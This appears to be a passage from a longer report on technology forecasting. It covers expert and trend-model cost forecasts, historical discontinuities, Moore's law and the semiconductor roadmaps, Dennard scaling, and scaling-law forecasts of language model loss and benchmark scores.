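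A back-test applies one rule mechanically, while a real forecaster has to make judgements, and the back-test's error margins cover those judgements only if it included the same kind. For electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, a forecaster can assume that every manufacturer in the world learns from all the others, or that each region or type of electrolyser has its own experience curve. *The structure of technological learning* finds that these assumptions lead to substantially different forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling. A forecaster also has to choose which period of data to use. *From Sputnik to Starship* forecasts that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. Its main scenario assumes that the mass of payload sent into orbit keeps growing at its average rate since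 2010, a starting point chosen because a statistical test suggested that costs began to fall faster with experience at about that time. If that acceleration proves temporary, the forecast will be too optimistic.

### Experts against trend models

Experts may know about a new factory design or a coming shortage that has not yet affected prices. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such knowledge improves forecasts. It compared experts' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with forecasts from four statistical methods based on Moore's law or Wright's law, and checked both against actual costs in 2019.

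The statistical methods' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Their median forecasts were also closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre involved in the study. The experts tended to be overconfident, and their ranges for 2030 were again narrower than the models'.

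In five of the six cases, costs fell faster than both groups expected. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was change across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six cases are closer to one test than to six independent ones. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead, and CMCC reports that the researchers warn against concluding that models outperform experts in general.

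The bias has not been consistent, so forecasting faster progress next time would not reliably correct the error. In Farmer and Lafond's larger sample, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than the trend. They also mention American nuclear power, for which experts' cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Trend models are of little use when a technology is too new to have a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues developed in 2024 to use experts in such cases. They asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much customising they need, then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for similar designs. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. Experts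 seem to be better at describing a technology's design than at predicting its future price. The results also fit the theory of McNerney and colleagues that designs with tightly linked parts improve slowly.

### Sudden jumps in historical trends

The random walk model assumes shocks of ordinary size. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their cost data, but few of their series are long enough to contain a rare event. The research group AI Impacts searched much longer histories for sudden jumps, to judge whether progress in AI might jump in the same way.

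AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record rose by two units a year until it reached 600, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years. AI Impacts looked for jumps of at least ten years and classed those of 100 years or more as large. It called a jump robust if, in its judgement, the jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

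The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, spread over 20 of the trends. Of these jumps, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one invention can set records in several trends. The events include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

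AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so its figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend but accounted for 14% of all progress on average. A forecaster who ignores them will therefore usually be right, with occasional large errors.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the sizes of British warships fitted an even steeper curve that headed towards infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Ship sizes did not keep following the curve, and by many measures it took 40 years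 to build a larger ship.

Jumps often coincided with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of these at least one coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducts electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987, a new ceramic raised it by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it is confirmed, a forecaster who sees a large jump should doubt the old rate of progress as well as the old level.

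Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. Telecommunications capacity and particle accelerators had no jumps, and neither did the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, a neural network that did strikingly well in a 2012 image-recognition contest, was also less than ten years ahead of its trend, but that trend covered only two years.

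Some jumps arise when a steadily improving technology crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes got faster each year, but their speed had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first to do so, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Grace argues that people could have foreseen a similar jump with intercontinental missiles. A missile that coasts most of the way must start very fast to cross an ocean, so anyone following the speed of rockets could have estimated when they would overtake aircraft, but could not have done so from past Atlantic crossings alone.

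Such changes may not show up in costs. The atomic bomb released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that it made explosive power cheaper. A forecast of transistor costs also doesn't predict what people will build with a billion transistors. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* did poorly at picking breakthrough technologies, and suggests watching instead for components, such as chips, that improve quickly enough to make new products affordable. Cost trends would be useful for this, but someone would still have to think of the product and work out how cheap its parts must become.

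## Moore's law: forecasts, outcomes and the industry roadmap

Transistors improved quickly and unusually steadily, so they should be a good case for trend extrapolation. Published forecasts of their progress range from Moore's in 1965 to the detailed tables that the chip industry issued from the 1990s onwards. Moore's first forecast was off by a factor of two after ten years, and one of the industry's later forecasts, made by hundreds of specialists, was off by a factor of seven after fifteen years.

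### Moore's forecast for 1975

In 1964 executives from several chip companies made predictions at a conference in New York, as Moore recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006). Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to make 750 million logic gates, circuits that each carry out a single logical operation, every year by the mid-1970s. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse expected 250,000 gates on one wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. Together, these forecasts implied that the industry would need 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000 in total. Moore found Haggerty perceptive and Knowles ridiculous, but Knowles turned out to be right and Haggerty's figure was far too low. Hogan was close after allowing for inflation and larger wafers.

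Moore's own forecast a year later started from a chip with about 60 components, which Fairchild had built but not yet put on sale. Many customers doubted that such chips would ever be practical, because only 10% to 20% of individual transistors worked. If each transistor had a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, a chip with eight would work about three times in a million. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* explains that failures were not independent, because one flaw could ruin several neighboring transistors. A chip with eight transistors therefore worked about as often as a single transistor did.

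By 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, about half the 65,000 Moore had forecast. He had predicted a thousandfold rise, with the number of components doubling every 12 months, so the chip was one year behind his forecast. The number had actually doubled about every 13 months.

Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, does not count this as a success. Moore had forecast the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, but by 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips. The memory chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which Intel soon withdrew and which was probably not the cheapest per component. Intel's 8080 microprocessor, from the same period, had only 4,500 transistors. However, Tuomi also mentions a conventional memory chip that Intel introduced in 1975, with about 16,000 transistors and as many capacitors. That also makes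 about 32,000 components, so Moore's forecast was a near miss even without the CCD.

### The 1975 revision

Moore lowered his forecast in 1975 after working out where the growth had come from. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, gives the calculation:

growth in components = growth in chip area × growth in density from smaller features × "cleverness"

Between about 1960 and 1975, chip area grew 20-fold and smaller features raised density 32-fold. Together, these explain a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Moore put the total increase at about 64,000-fold and attributed the remaining factor of 100 to cleverness, mainly better layouts that wasted less space. That factor accounts for 6.6 of the 16 doublings, a share Moore rounded up to half.

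CCD memories packed their components so tightly that they left almost no space to save. Moore concluded that designers would soon run out of ways to save space and that the pace would then fall by half, to one doubling every two years. He expected new CCD products to keep up the old pace for five years before the slowdown. But radiation from the packaging material corrupted the data in CCD memories, and Intel abandoned them. The slowdown began immediately, and by 1980 Moore's forecast was too high by a factor of almost six. He later wrote, "I knew too much," because his inside knowledge of Intel's plans had made the forecast worse.

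Tuomi objects that Moore calculated the contribution of cleverness from a chip with 64,000 components, although the chip on his chart had about 32,000. The objection is fair but changes little, because cleverness still accounts for 38% of the doublings with the smaller number. Moore's reason for expecting a slowdown was sound, even though his arithmetic was imprecise and his timing was wrong.

He also extrapolated wafer size and some other trends to show how ridiculous extrapolation can become. The trend pointed to wafers 57 inches across by 2000, but in 2005 the industry's largest were about 12 inches.

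### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's reply

After 1975, people used "Moore's law" for several different rates. According to Flamm, the capacity of memory chips quadrupled every three years, which is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. For microprocessors, doubling took about two years. Many writers attributed the 18-month figure to Moore, who denied that it was his. Tuomi argues that people sustained the law by choosing whichever version and data fitted, and that it "never was valid".

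The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors grew unevenly. Tuomi finds that it doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium families. The count then jumped when Intel moved cache memory, which holds data the processor needs quickly, onto the same chip as the processor. One version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and another that appeared a couple of months later had 19 million. Most of the extra transistors were memory that had previously been on separate chips.

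Over the whole period, however, the two-year version fits well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, so the count doubled every two years or slightly more on average. The table compares the actual counts with forecasts that start in 1971.

| Year | Actual transistors | Doubling every 24 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
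| 1971 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 1997 | 7.5 million | 18 million | 370 million |
| 2000 | 42 million | 52 million | 1.5 billion |

The forecast of a doubling every two years is about 2.5 times too high for 1997 but only 25% too high for 2000. It benefits from hindsight, because in 1971 Moore was still forecasting a doubling every year.

Kurzweil replied to Tuomi by comparing two computers, in a passage Rieber quotes in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. In 1967 Kurzweil had used a computer at MIT that cost several million dollars and carried out a quarter of a million instructions per second. He had recently bought one for $2,000 that carried out a billion. If Tuomi were right, Kurzweil wrote, neither machine could have existed. But Tuomi had denied that computers improved at a constant rate, not that they had improved enormously. Two machines cannot show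 whether the rate was constant, because an exponential curve can pass through any two points.

Rieber concludes that Tuomi used "exponential" strictly and Kurzweil used it loosely. The loose sense is enough to estimate roughly how powerful computers will be in thirty years, but a company designing a product for release in three years needs the strict one.

### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

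For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. Suppose engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions, and its voltage, by a factor k. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives a typical k of 1.4 for each new generation of chips. Three things follow:

- k² times as many gates fit on the same area, about twice as many.
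- Each gate can switch k times as fast.
- Each switch takes 1/k³ of the energy, a little over a third. Energy depends on capacitance (the charge a wire holds per volt), which falls by k, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by k².

Power per unit of area therefore changes by

k² × k × 1/k³ = 1

so it stays the same. Chips could double in complexity and run faster without getting hotter.

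In practice, processors did get hotter, because designers raised clock speeds, the number of steps a processor takes each second, faster than the transistors alone allowed. Kahng (2002) explains in *ITRS-2001 Overview* that clock speeds had been doubling with each generation. Faster transistors multiplied the speed by 1.4, and dividing the work into shorter steps multiplied it by another 1.4. The shorter steps also raised power per unit of area by a factor of 1.4. By the 2000s processors were approaching 130 watts, the limit for air cooling according to the National Research Council.

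Leakage then removed the benefit of lower voltages. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off, and the leak grows quickly as the voltage needed to switch it on falls. Dennard and his colleagues had already pointed out in 1974 that this property would not improve with size. Once transistors had shrunk below about 100 nanometres, in the early 2000s, engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. With a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls only by k, and power per unit of area changes by

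k² × k × 1/k = k²

or about a doubling with each generation. To keep chips cool, designers had to stop raising the clock speed.

The same formulas show how gains in energy efficiency slowed. Under Dennard scaling, each generation of chips could perform about 2.7 times as many operations as the last with the same energy. With a fixed voltage, the gain falls to 1.4 times. Real chips differ from these ideal figures, but since the slowdown designers have had to find savings elsewhere, for example by building chips that do only one kind of calculation.

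Clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in about 2004 and have mostly stayed near 4 gigahertz (4 billion steps per second) since. Growth in the performance of single processors, which had exceeded 50% a year for 16 years, also slowed. Transistor counts kept rising because manufacturers put several processors on each chip. Extrapolating the trends in 2000 would have given a good forecast of transistor counts but a poor one of how much faster an ordinary program would run, because a program gains from several processors only if programmers can divide up its work.

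### The roadmap's forecasts

The industry's forecasters did not predict the break in the clock speed trend. Kahng chaired the chip design group for the 2001 edition of the industry's shared technology roadmap. The roadmap's tables gave clock speeds of 6.7 gigahertz for 2007, 11.5 for 2010 and 28.8 for 2016.

Kahng's group expected clock-speed growth to slow from a doubling every two years to one every three, and then to one every five after 2010, mostly because it is difficult to divide work into ever shorter steps. The roadmap's clock-speed model did not include a firm limit on power until 2007. That year's edition started from 4.7 gigahertz and cut expected growth from 17% a year to 8%, and later editions cut it to about 4%. A scenario "without innovation" in design, which the roadmap's planners drew up in 2000, came much closer to actual speeds, with about 6 gigahertz in 2016.

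These errors spread beyond the industry. Kurzweil's 2005 book charted clock speeds using the roadmap's projections up to 2016, so much of the chart's smooth exponential line consisted of forecasts that later proved wrong.

The same roadmaps underestimated how quickly features would shrink. The table compares forecasts from two editions with the dates of actual microprocessors given in Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*.

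| Generation (nanometres) | Date in 1994 roadmap | Date in 2001 roadmap | Actual microprocessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1998 | – | 1998 |
| 180 | 2001 | – | 1999 |
| 130 | 2004 | 2001 | 2001 |
| 90–100 | 2007 | 2004 | 2004 |
| 65–70 | 2010 | 2007 | 2006 |
| 32 | – | 2013 | 2010 |
| 22 | – | 2016 | 2012 |

The comparison is rough, because the name of a generation did not match every measurement on its chips. In the 130-nanometre generation of 2001, for example, the gates of fast processors were only 65 nanometres long. Still, the 1994 planners expected a new generation every three years, and the industry introduced one about every two. The 2001 edition predicted a return to the three-year pace for memory, a prediction that Kahng said had been made before.

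The 1994 roadmap was too optimistic about memory, projecting that the capacity of the largest chips would grow 256-fold between 1998 and 2010. According to a textbook that Rieber quotes, capacity doubled every two years from 1998 to 2006 but only once between 2006 and 2010, growing about 32-fold in total. The same roadmap underestimated how fast feature sizes would shrink, although both trends were supposed to follow Moore's law.

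### Predictions of the end

Forecasts that chips would stop improving have a poor record too. In the late 1970s, many engineers expected photolithography, which uses light to print circuits on silicon, to become useless by the mid-1980s. Moore had once concluded that wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch would yield no working chips. The 1999 roadmap warned that a "red brick wall" of problems without known solutions might block further shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition changed the date to 2003. Engineers overcame these problems partly by finding a new insulating material, which cut one kind of leakage more than a hundredfold in Intel's tests.

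A roadmap report quoted by AnandTech says that publications have announced the end of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s, and that the trend has continued by "morphing from one scaling method to another". These failed predictions are a good reason to doubt the next one. But if any new kind of improvement counts as a continuation, no outcome could prove the law wrong. Clock speeds did stop rising, and a company whose plans relied on faster clocks would have gained nothing from the continued growth in the number of components per chip.

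Cost is another measure that can part from the number of components. Flamm derives a simple forecast for it:

cost per component = cost per area of silicon × area per chip / components per chip

If components per chip quadruple every three years while chip area doubles and the cost of silicon per unit of area stays the same, the cost per component halves every three years, or falls by 21% a year. Actual prices of memory chips and microprocessors fell by about 30% a year between 1974 and 1995, but much less steadily than component counts rose. Memory prices fell by 40% a year from 1975 to 1985, by 20% a year from 1985 to 1994, and by 64% a year from late 1995 to late 1998.

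The cost of silicon per unit area, once constant, had by 2015 been rising by about 10% a year for a decade because such tiny features were so difficult to print, according to an article in IEEE Spectrum by the lithography specialist Chris Mack. The area of each transistor had been shrinking by about 25% a year, so cost per transistor still fell by about 17% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825). If shrinking had slowed to 9% a year, the cost would have stopped falling. Mack suggested that 2015 might be the year when transistors began to get more expensive. He was known for announcing the end of Moore's law at conferences, and had once made a bet, which ended in a draw, on the future of extreme ultraviolet lithography, a printing method that the industry had expected as early as 2004.

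That method reached mass production in about 2019, and the number of transistors per chip has kept growing. Nvidia's B200 AI chip, announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors, about 5,000 times as many as the Pentium 4 had in 2000, which is still a doubling every two years. But the B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, each with only 30% more transistors than Nvidia's single-piece H100 of 2022. Most of the increase over the H100 came from using more silicon, which costs more. The B200 performs a little over twice as many 16-bit calculations per second as the H100, but draws about 1,000 watts instead of 700. Each new manufacturing generation used to double transistor density, but the manufacturer TSMC advertised an increase of about 15% for its 2-nanometre generation, which entered mass production in late 2025.

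Transistor count, density, energy efficiency and cost per transistor therefore no longer improve together. The largest chips still gain transistors at about the rate Moore forecast in 1975, but density and energy efficiency improve more slowly than they did under Dennard scaling. Smaller transistors are also no longer automatically cheaper.

### How the roadmaps worked

A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, masks, light-sensitive coatings and testing equipment, mostly from different companies. If one company is three years late, the others have spent their money too early, so each needs some idea of when the rest will be ready.

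The American chip industry's trade association sponsored a first roadmap in 1992, when Japanese competitors had overtaken American firms and shrinking transistors was getting harder. Full national editions followed in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). New editions appeared in odd-numbered years and smaller updates in even-numbered ones. Three conferences took place each year, in Europe, the United States and Asia. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition.

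Each edition looked 15 years ahead, or five generations at the expected three-year pace. Kyu describes how the work and its funding were divided:

1. For the first two generations, the technology was mostly known, and companies paid for their own development.
2. For the third and fourth, several options existed but none had proved itself, so companies, universities and governments shared the research.
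3. For the fifth, many requirements had no known solution, and the money came mainly from universities, government laboratories and research consortia.

Planners set overall targets, and specialist groups worked out what each part of the industry would have to supply. In the 2001 edition of the roadmap, the finest lines on memory chips were to shrink from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 65 in 2007. To print them, machines would have to align one layer of the chip with the next to within 45 nanometres in 2001 and 23 in 2007. A toolmaker could see how accurate its next machine had to be and when customers would want it, and a chipmaker could plan a factory for the same date. A university could look for a "red brick", a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet.

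Kyu finds that the roadmap contained neither market forecasts nor instructions for doing research, and compares its role to advice from expert consultants. Its numbers served as both requirements and predictions, which Kahng lists among the tensions in the process. The figure of 28.8 gigahertz for clock speed was partly a statement of what the industry wanted, so the industry's failure to reach it does not show that every contributor believed in it. But a supplier who treated it as a prediction would have been wrong whatever the contributors believed.

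### Whether the forecast made itself true

If companies believe that chips will improve on schedule, they may invest enough to make it happen. Moore thought this had happened. In his account, the industry did not study its own pace in the early years, but once companies recognised that a new generation arrived every three years, they began to aim for two to get ahead of their competitors. He believed that awareness of the trend sped it up, and that the published three-year schedule became wrong partly because people had read it.

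*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore designed the law as a tool to drive innovation, sell chips and outcompete other companies. Intel could keep to the law's pace only if its suppliers developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law widely and set up the national and international roadmaps. Lécuyer credits their management of the roadmaps with helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. Moore therefore benefited from the influence he described, though he was also well placed to observe it.

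The memory market of the early 1980s shows how competition could enforce a pace without a roadmap. Most American companies tried experimental techniques for their 64-kilobit memory chips and ran into delays. In earlier years customers would have waited, and the whole generation would have come late. This time Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years ahead. Motorola and Texas Instruments caught up by redesigning their chips at great expense. By 1983 Japanese companies held about three-quarters of the world market for 64-kilobit chips, and manufacturers could no longer assume that their rivals would be late too.

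This evidence supports a milder version of the claim that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies kept up because falling behind was ruinous. They would have had that incentive even if Moore had never published a forecast, but the familiar curve helped them predict how fast their rivals would move.

Tuomi rejects the idea that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy and attributes progress to unusual economic conditions. Memory chips and microprocessors were general-purpose products, so manufacturers could sell one design in huge numbers and leave software companies to pay for adapting it to each use. For decades customers bought almost everything the industry could make. When demand weakened in the mid-1980s, belief in the trend was not enough to keep Intel in the memory market. The company had a leading one-megabit chip ready but left rather than spend $400 million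 on factories. Dennard scaling also helped, because each round of shrinking brought faster and cheaper products, and their sales helped to pay for the next round.

Clock speeds provide the best evidence that a shared target is not enough to sustain progress. They stopped rising once chips became too hot, even though the industry had published targets, customers wanted faster processors, and companies had been competing on speed for years.

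It is much harder to tell whether progress would have been slower without the targets. The number of components per chip doubled fastest in the 1960s and early 1970s, before the trend had a name, and Moore later recalled that nobody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast. A self-fulfilling prophecy therefore cannot explain how the trend began. Transistors did shrink faster after the first roadmaps appeared in the 1990s, as they would if the targets sped up progress. But demand for personal computers surged in the same decade, and research effort was also growing. Any of these could have caused the acceleration, and there was no comparable chip industry without a roadmap to check against.

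Even if later progress matched the roadmap, that would not show that the roadmap caused it, because the planners took many of their targets from past trends. Kahng compared the roadmap to a car whose drivers had "looked mostly in the rear-view mirror". If the trend continued for other reasons, the industry would have met the targets even if nobody had followed them.

It is hard to tell from the end of the ITRS whether the roadmap had sustained the pace of progress. Its last edition appeared in 2015, when a new factory cost about $14 billion and shrinking transistors further was already difficult, and a successor with a broader agenda published its first report in 2017. A slowdown after 2015 could be due to weaker coordination, higher costs or physical limits, because all three became problems at about the same time.

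## Scaling experiments: what small AI models reveal about large ones

Developers of language models can train many small models under controlled conditions, changing one thing at a time, and use the results to forecast how a far more expensive model will turn out. The chip industry's history allows no such experiment, because nobody can rerun it without the industry's roadmap to see what difference the roadmap made. Forecasts from small models work well for pretraining loss, but they are less dependable for scores on particular tasks and can miss methods whose benefits appear only in large runs.

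### Predicting a large run from small ones

The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a series of small models of increasing size, using the same method and data.
2. Fit the scaling law to their losses.
3. Use the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model.
4. Train the larger model and compare its loss with the prediction.

Suppose the small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and the fitted curve is the one from the earlier example, with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent α of 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about 11% of the reducible loss, the part above the floor.

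| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 | measured |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.59 | measured |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2.49 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.41 | forecast |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 2.33 | forecast |

If the true exponent is 0.045, the largest run will end at a loss of 2.36 instead of 2.33, an error of about 1%. But reaching 2.33 will take about 2.8 times as much compute as planned. A forecast that is very accurate about loss can therefore still greatly underestimate the compute needed to reach a target loss.

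Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 435 small models to find good settings. From those with the lowest loss for their compute, they chose four designs with between 11 million and 411 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Five runs with these designs, which took about 100 hours on one AI chip, were enough to fit the curve. They used the curve to predict the losses of two models accurately, though each model took roughly 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. One of the two had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 640 tokens per parameter, twice the highest ratio in the five runs. Developers often train small models on this much text because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards.

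### Kaplan, Hoffmann and GPT-4

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models fell predictably as the models were scaled up over many orders of magnitude. Their fits also implied that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more text. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), developers followed this advice and so trained early large models on too little text.

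Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022, finding that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times larger on ten times as much text. Their model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with about as much compute.

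Kaplan's team had gone wrong partly because of quirks of small models. When counting a model's size, they left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model but a minor share of a large one. They also gave every run a warm-up period of the same length, which takes up a larger share of a short run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the two teams' recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that by 2023 a developer following the older recipe would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result, a problem the small runs did not reveal.

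The best-known successful forecast is of the performance of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of its own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI noted that models sometimes got worse at individual problems as they grew, though the overall trend was smooth. GPT-4 shows that long-range forecasts can work, but it can't show how often they do, because companies can choose which forecasts to publish.

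### Errors in small experiments

Before each training run, a developer must choose hyperparameters, settings such as how far each step adjusts the model. Lourie and colleagues fitted a scaling law to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 combinations a law was clearly visible, and with 256 it was accurate. How they counted parameters, which earlier researchers had argued about, mattered much less.

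A careless search for training settings affects small models most. About 8% of random combinations of settings came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Poor tuning therefore tends to raise losses for the smallest models, which makes the curve look too steep and the forecast too optimistic. A thorough search is practical at small sizes, since a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about a thousand runs with 34 million.

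Careful tuning does not make very long forecasts reliable. Fitting the law to separate samples of small runs produced curves that agreed near the data but gave very different estimates of the floor. The forecast depends mostly on that floor when it extends far beyond the data.

This affected a comparison of two versions of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. The versions differ in where they place normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a manageable range. The "pre-norm" version did better over the range of sizes tested. The fitted curves implied that "post-norm" would eventually overtake it if each version had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both shared one. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm, as most developers now do, partly because it was easier to tune and did better at sizes close to those tested.

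### From loss to task scores

Most of the tokens that count towards a model's loss have little to do with any particular task, so a model may get better at predicting ordinary prose without getting better at arithmetic.

Gadre and colleagues linked loss to task scores with a second curve:

error = ε − k × e^(−γ × L)

Here L is the loss, and ε, k and γ are numbers fitted to small models. To forecast a large model's error rate, the paper first predicts the model's loss from its compute, then its error rate from that loss. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this method predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using about a twentieth of the model's compute.

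They had selected those 17 from 46 tasks, keeping only the ones on which a model with 154 million parameters scored at least ten points above chance. A forecaster could apply the same rule in advance, but it excludes every task that small models cannot yet do, which is often where a forecast would be most useful.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined all 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. The average over many tasks can still be predictable, because irregularities in individual tasks partly cancel out.

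The 39% figure depends on the set-up and the type of curve, so it is not a general success rate for forecasts. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in another team's, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details. The text used to measure loss also matters. For one reading-comprehension task, Lourie and colleagues found that measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets looked better.

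Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, skipped loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was first adjusted for lucky guesses. If α is 0.30, ten times the compute halves the negative logarithm of accuracy, which is the same as taking the square root of accuracy. Successive tenfold increases in compute would raise a score of 10% to 32%, then 56%, then 75%.

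They fitted this formula to smaller runs and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage points, though it was almost six on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Predicting loss first and then using it to predict scores gave errors about three times as large, because mistakes in the first step carried over into the second. Predictions became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. Models trained on web text alone followed similar curves on general questions but did no better than chance at code and mathematics.

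In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tested how far ahead such forecasts can go, using Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They set aside the model trained with the most compute and predicted its success rate on GSM8K problems from the others, starting with those that used the least compute and gradually adding those that used more. Forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute, or about thirtyfold when each model had 10,000 attempts per problem.

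Even the reliable forecasts typically missed by about 10% of the logarithm of the success rate for one attempt, so if the true rate was 5%, the forecast might be anywhere from 3.7% to 6.7%. The evidence comes from a single model family and 128 problems, and the hundredfold limit may not apply to other models or tests.

### Better predictors than loss

A model that cannot solve a problem may still assign a high probability to a correct next step. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this to better predict how models perform on tests. They gave each model expert solutions and recorded, for each token, the probability the model assigned to it, how uncertain the model's prediction was, and similar quantities. A combination of these measures predicted how 18 models would rank on difficult reasoning tests with a correlation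 of 0.81, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text.

The team also fitted curves to an early part of the training of one model with 7 billion parameters, and predicted its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as many steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The best measure varied from task to task. Because the test covered only one model, it is weaker evidence about models of other sizes.

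Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on records of earlier training runs instead of using a fixed formula. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The usual S-shaped formula had an error of 3.6 points, even when given the model's true later loss. The formula's errors were around four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones, so a curve that works for one family may predict another poorly.

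All of these methods forecast a particular model's performance. A company planning its budget may instead want to know what score it could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and the best available later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 models to estimate, for each level of compute, the score that only the best 2% of models should exceed. At 10^24 operations, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

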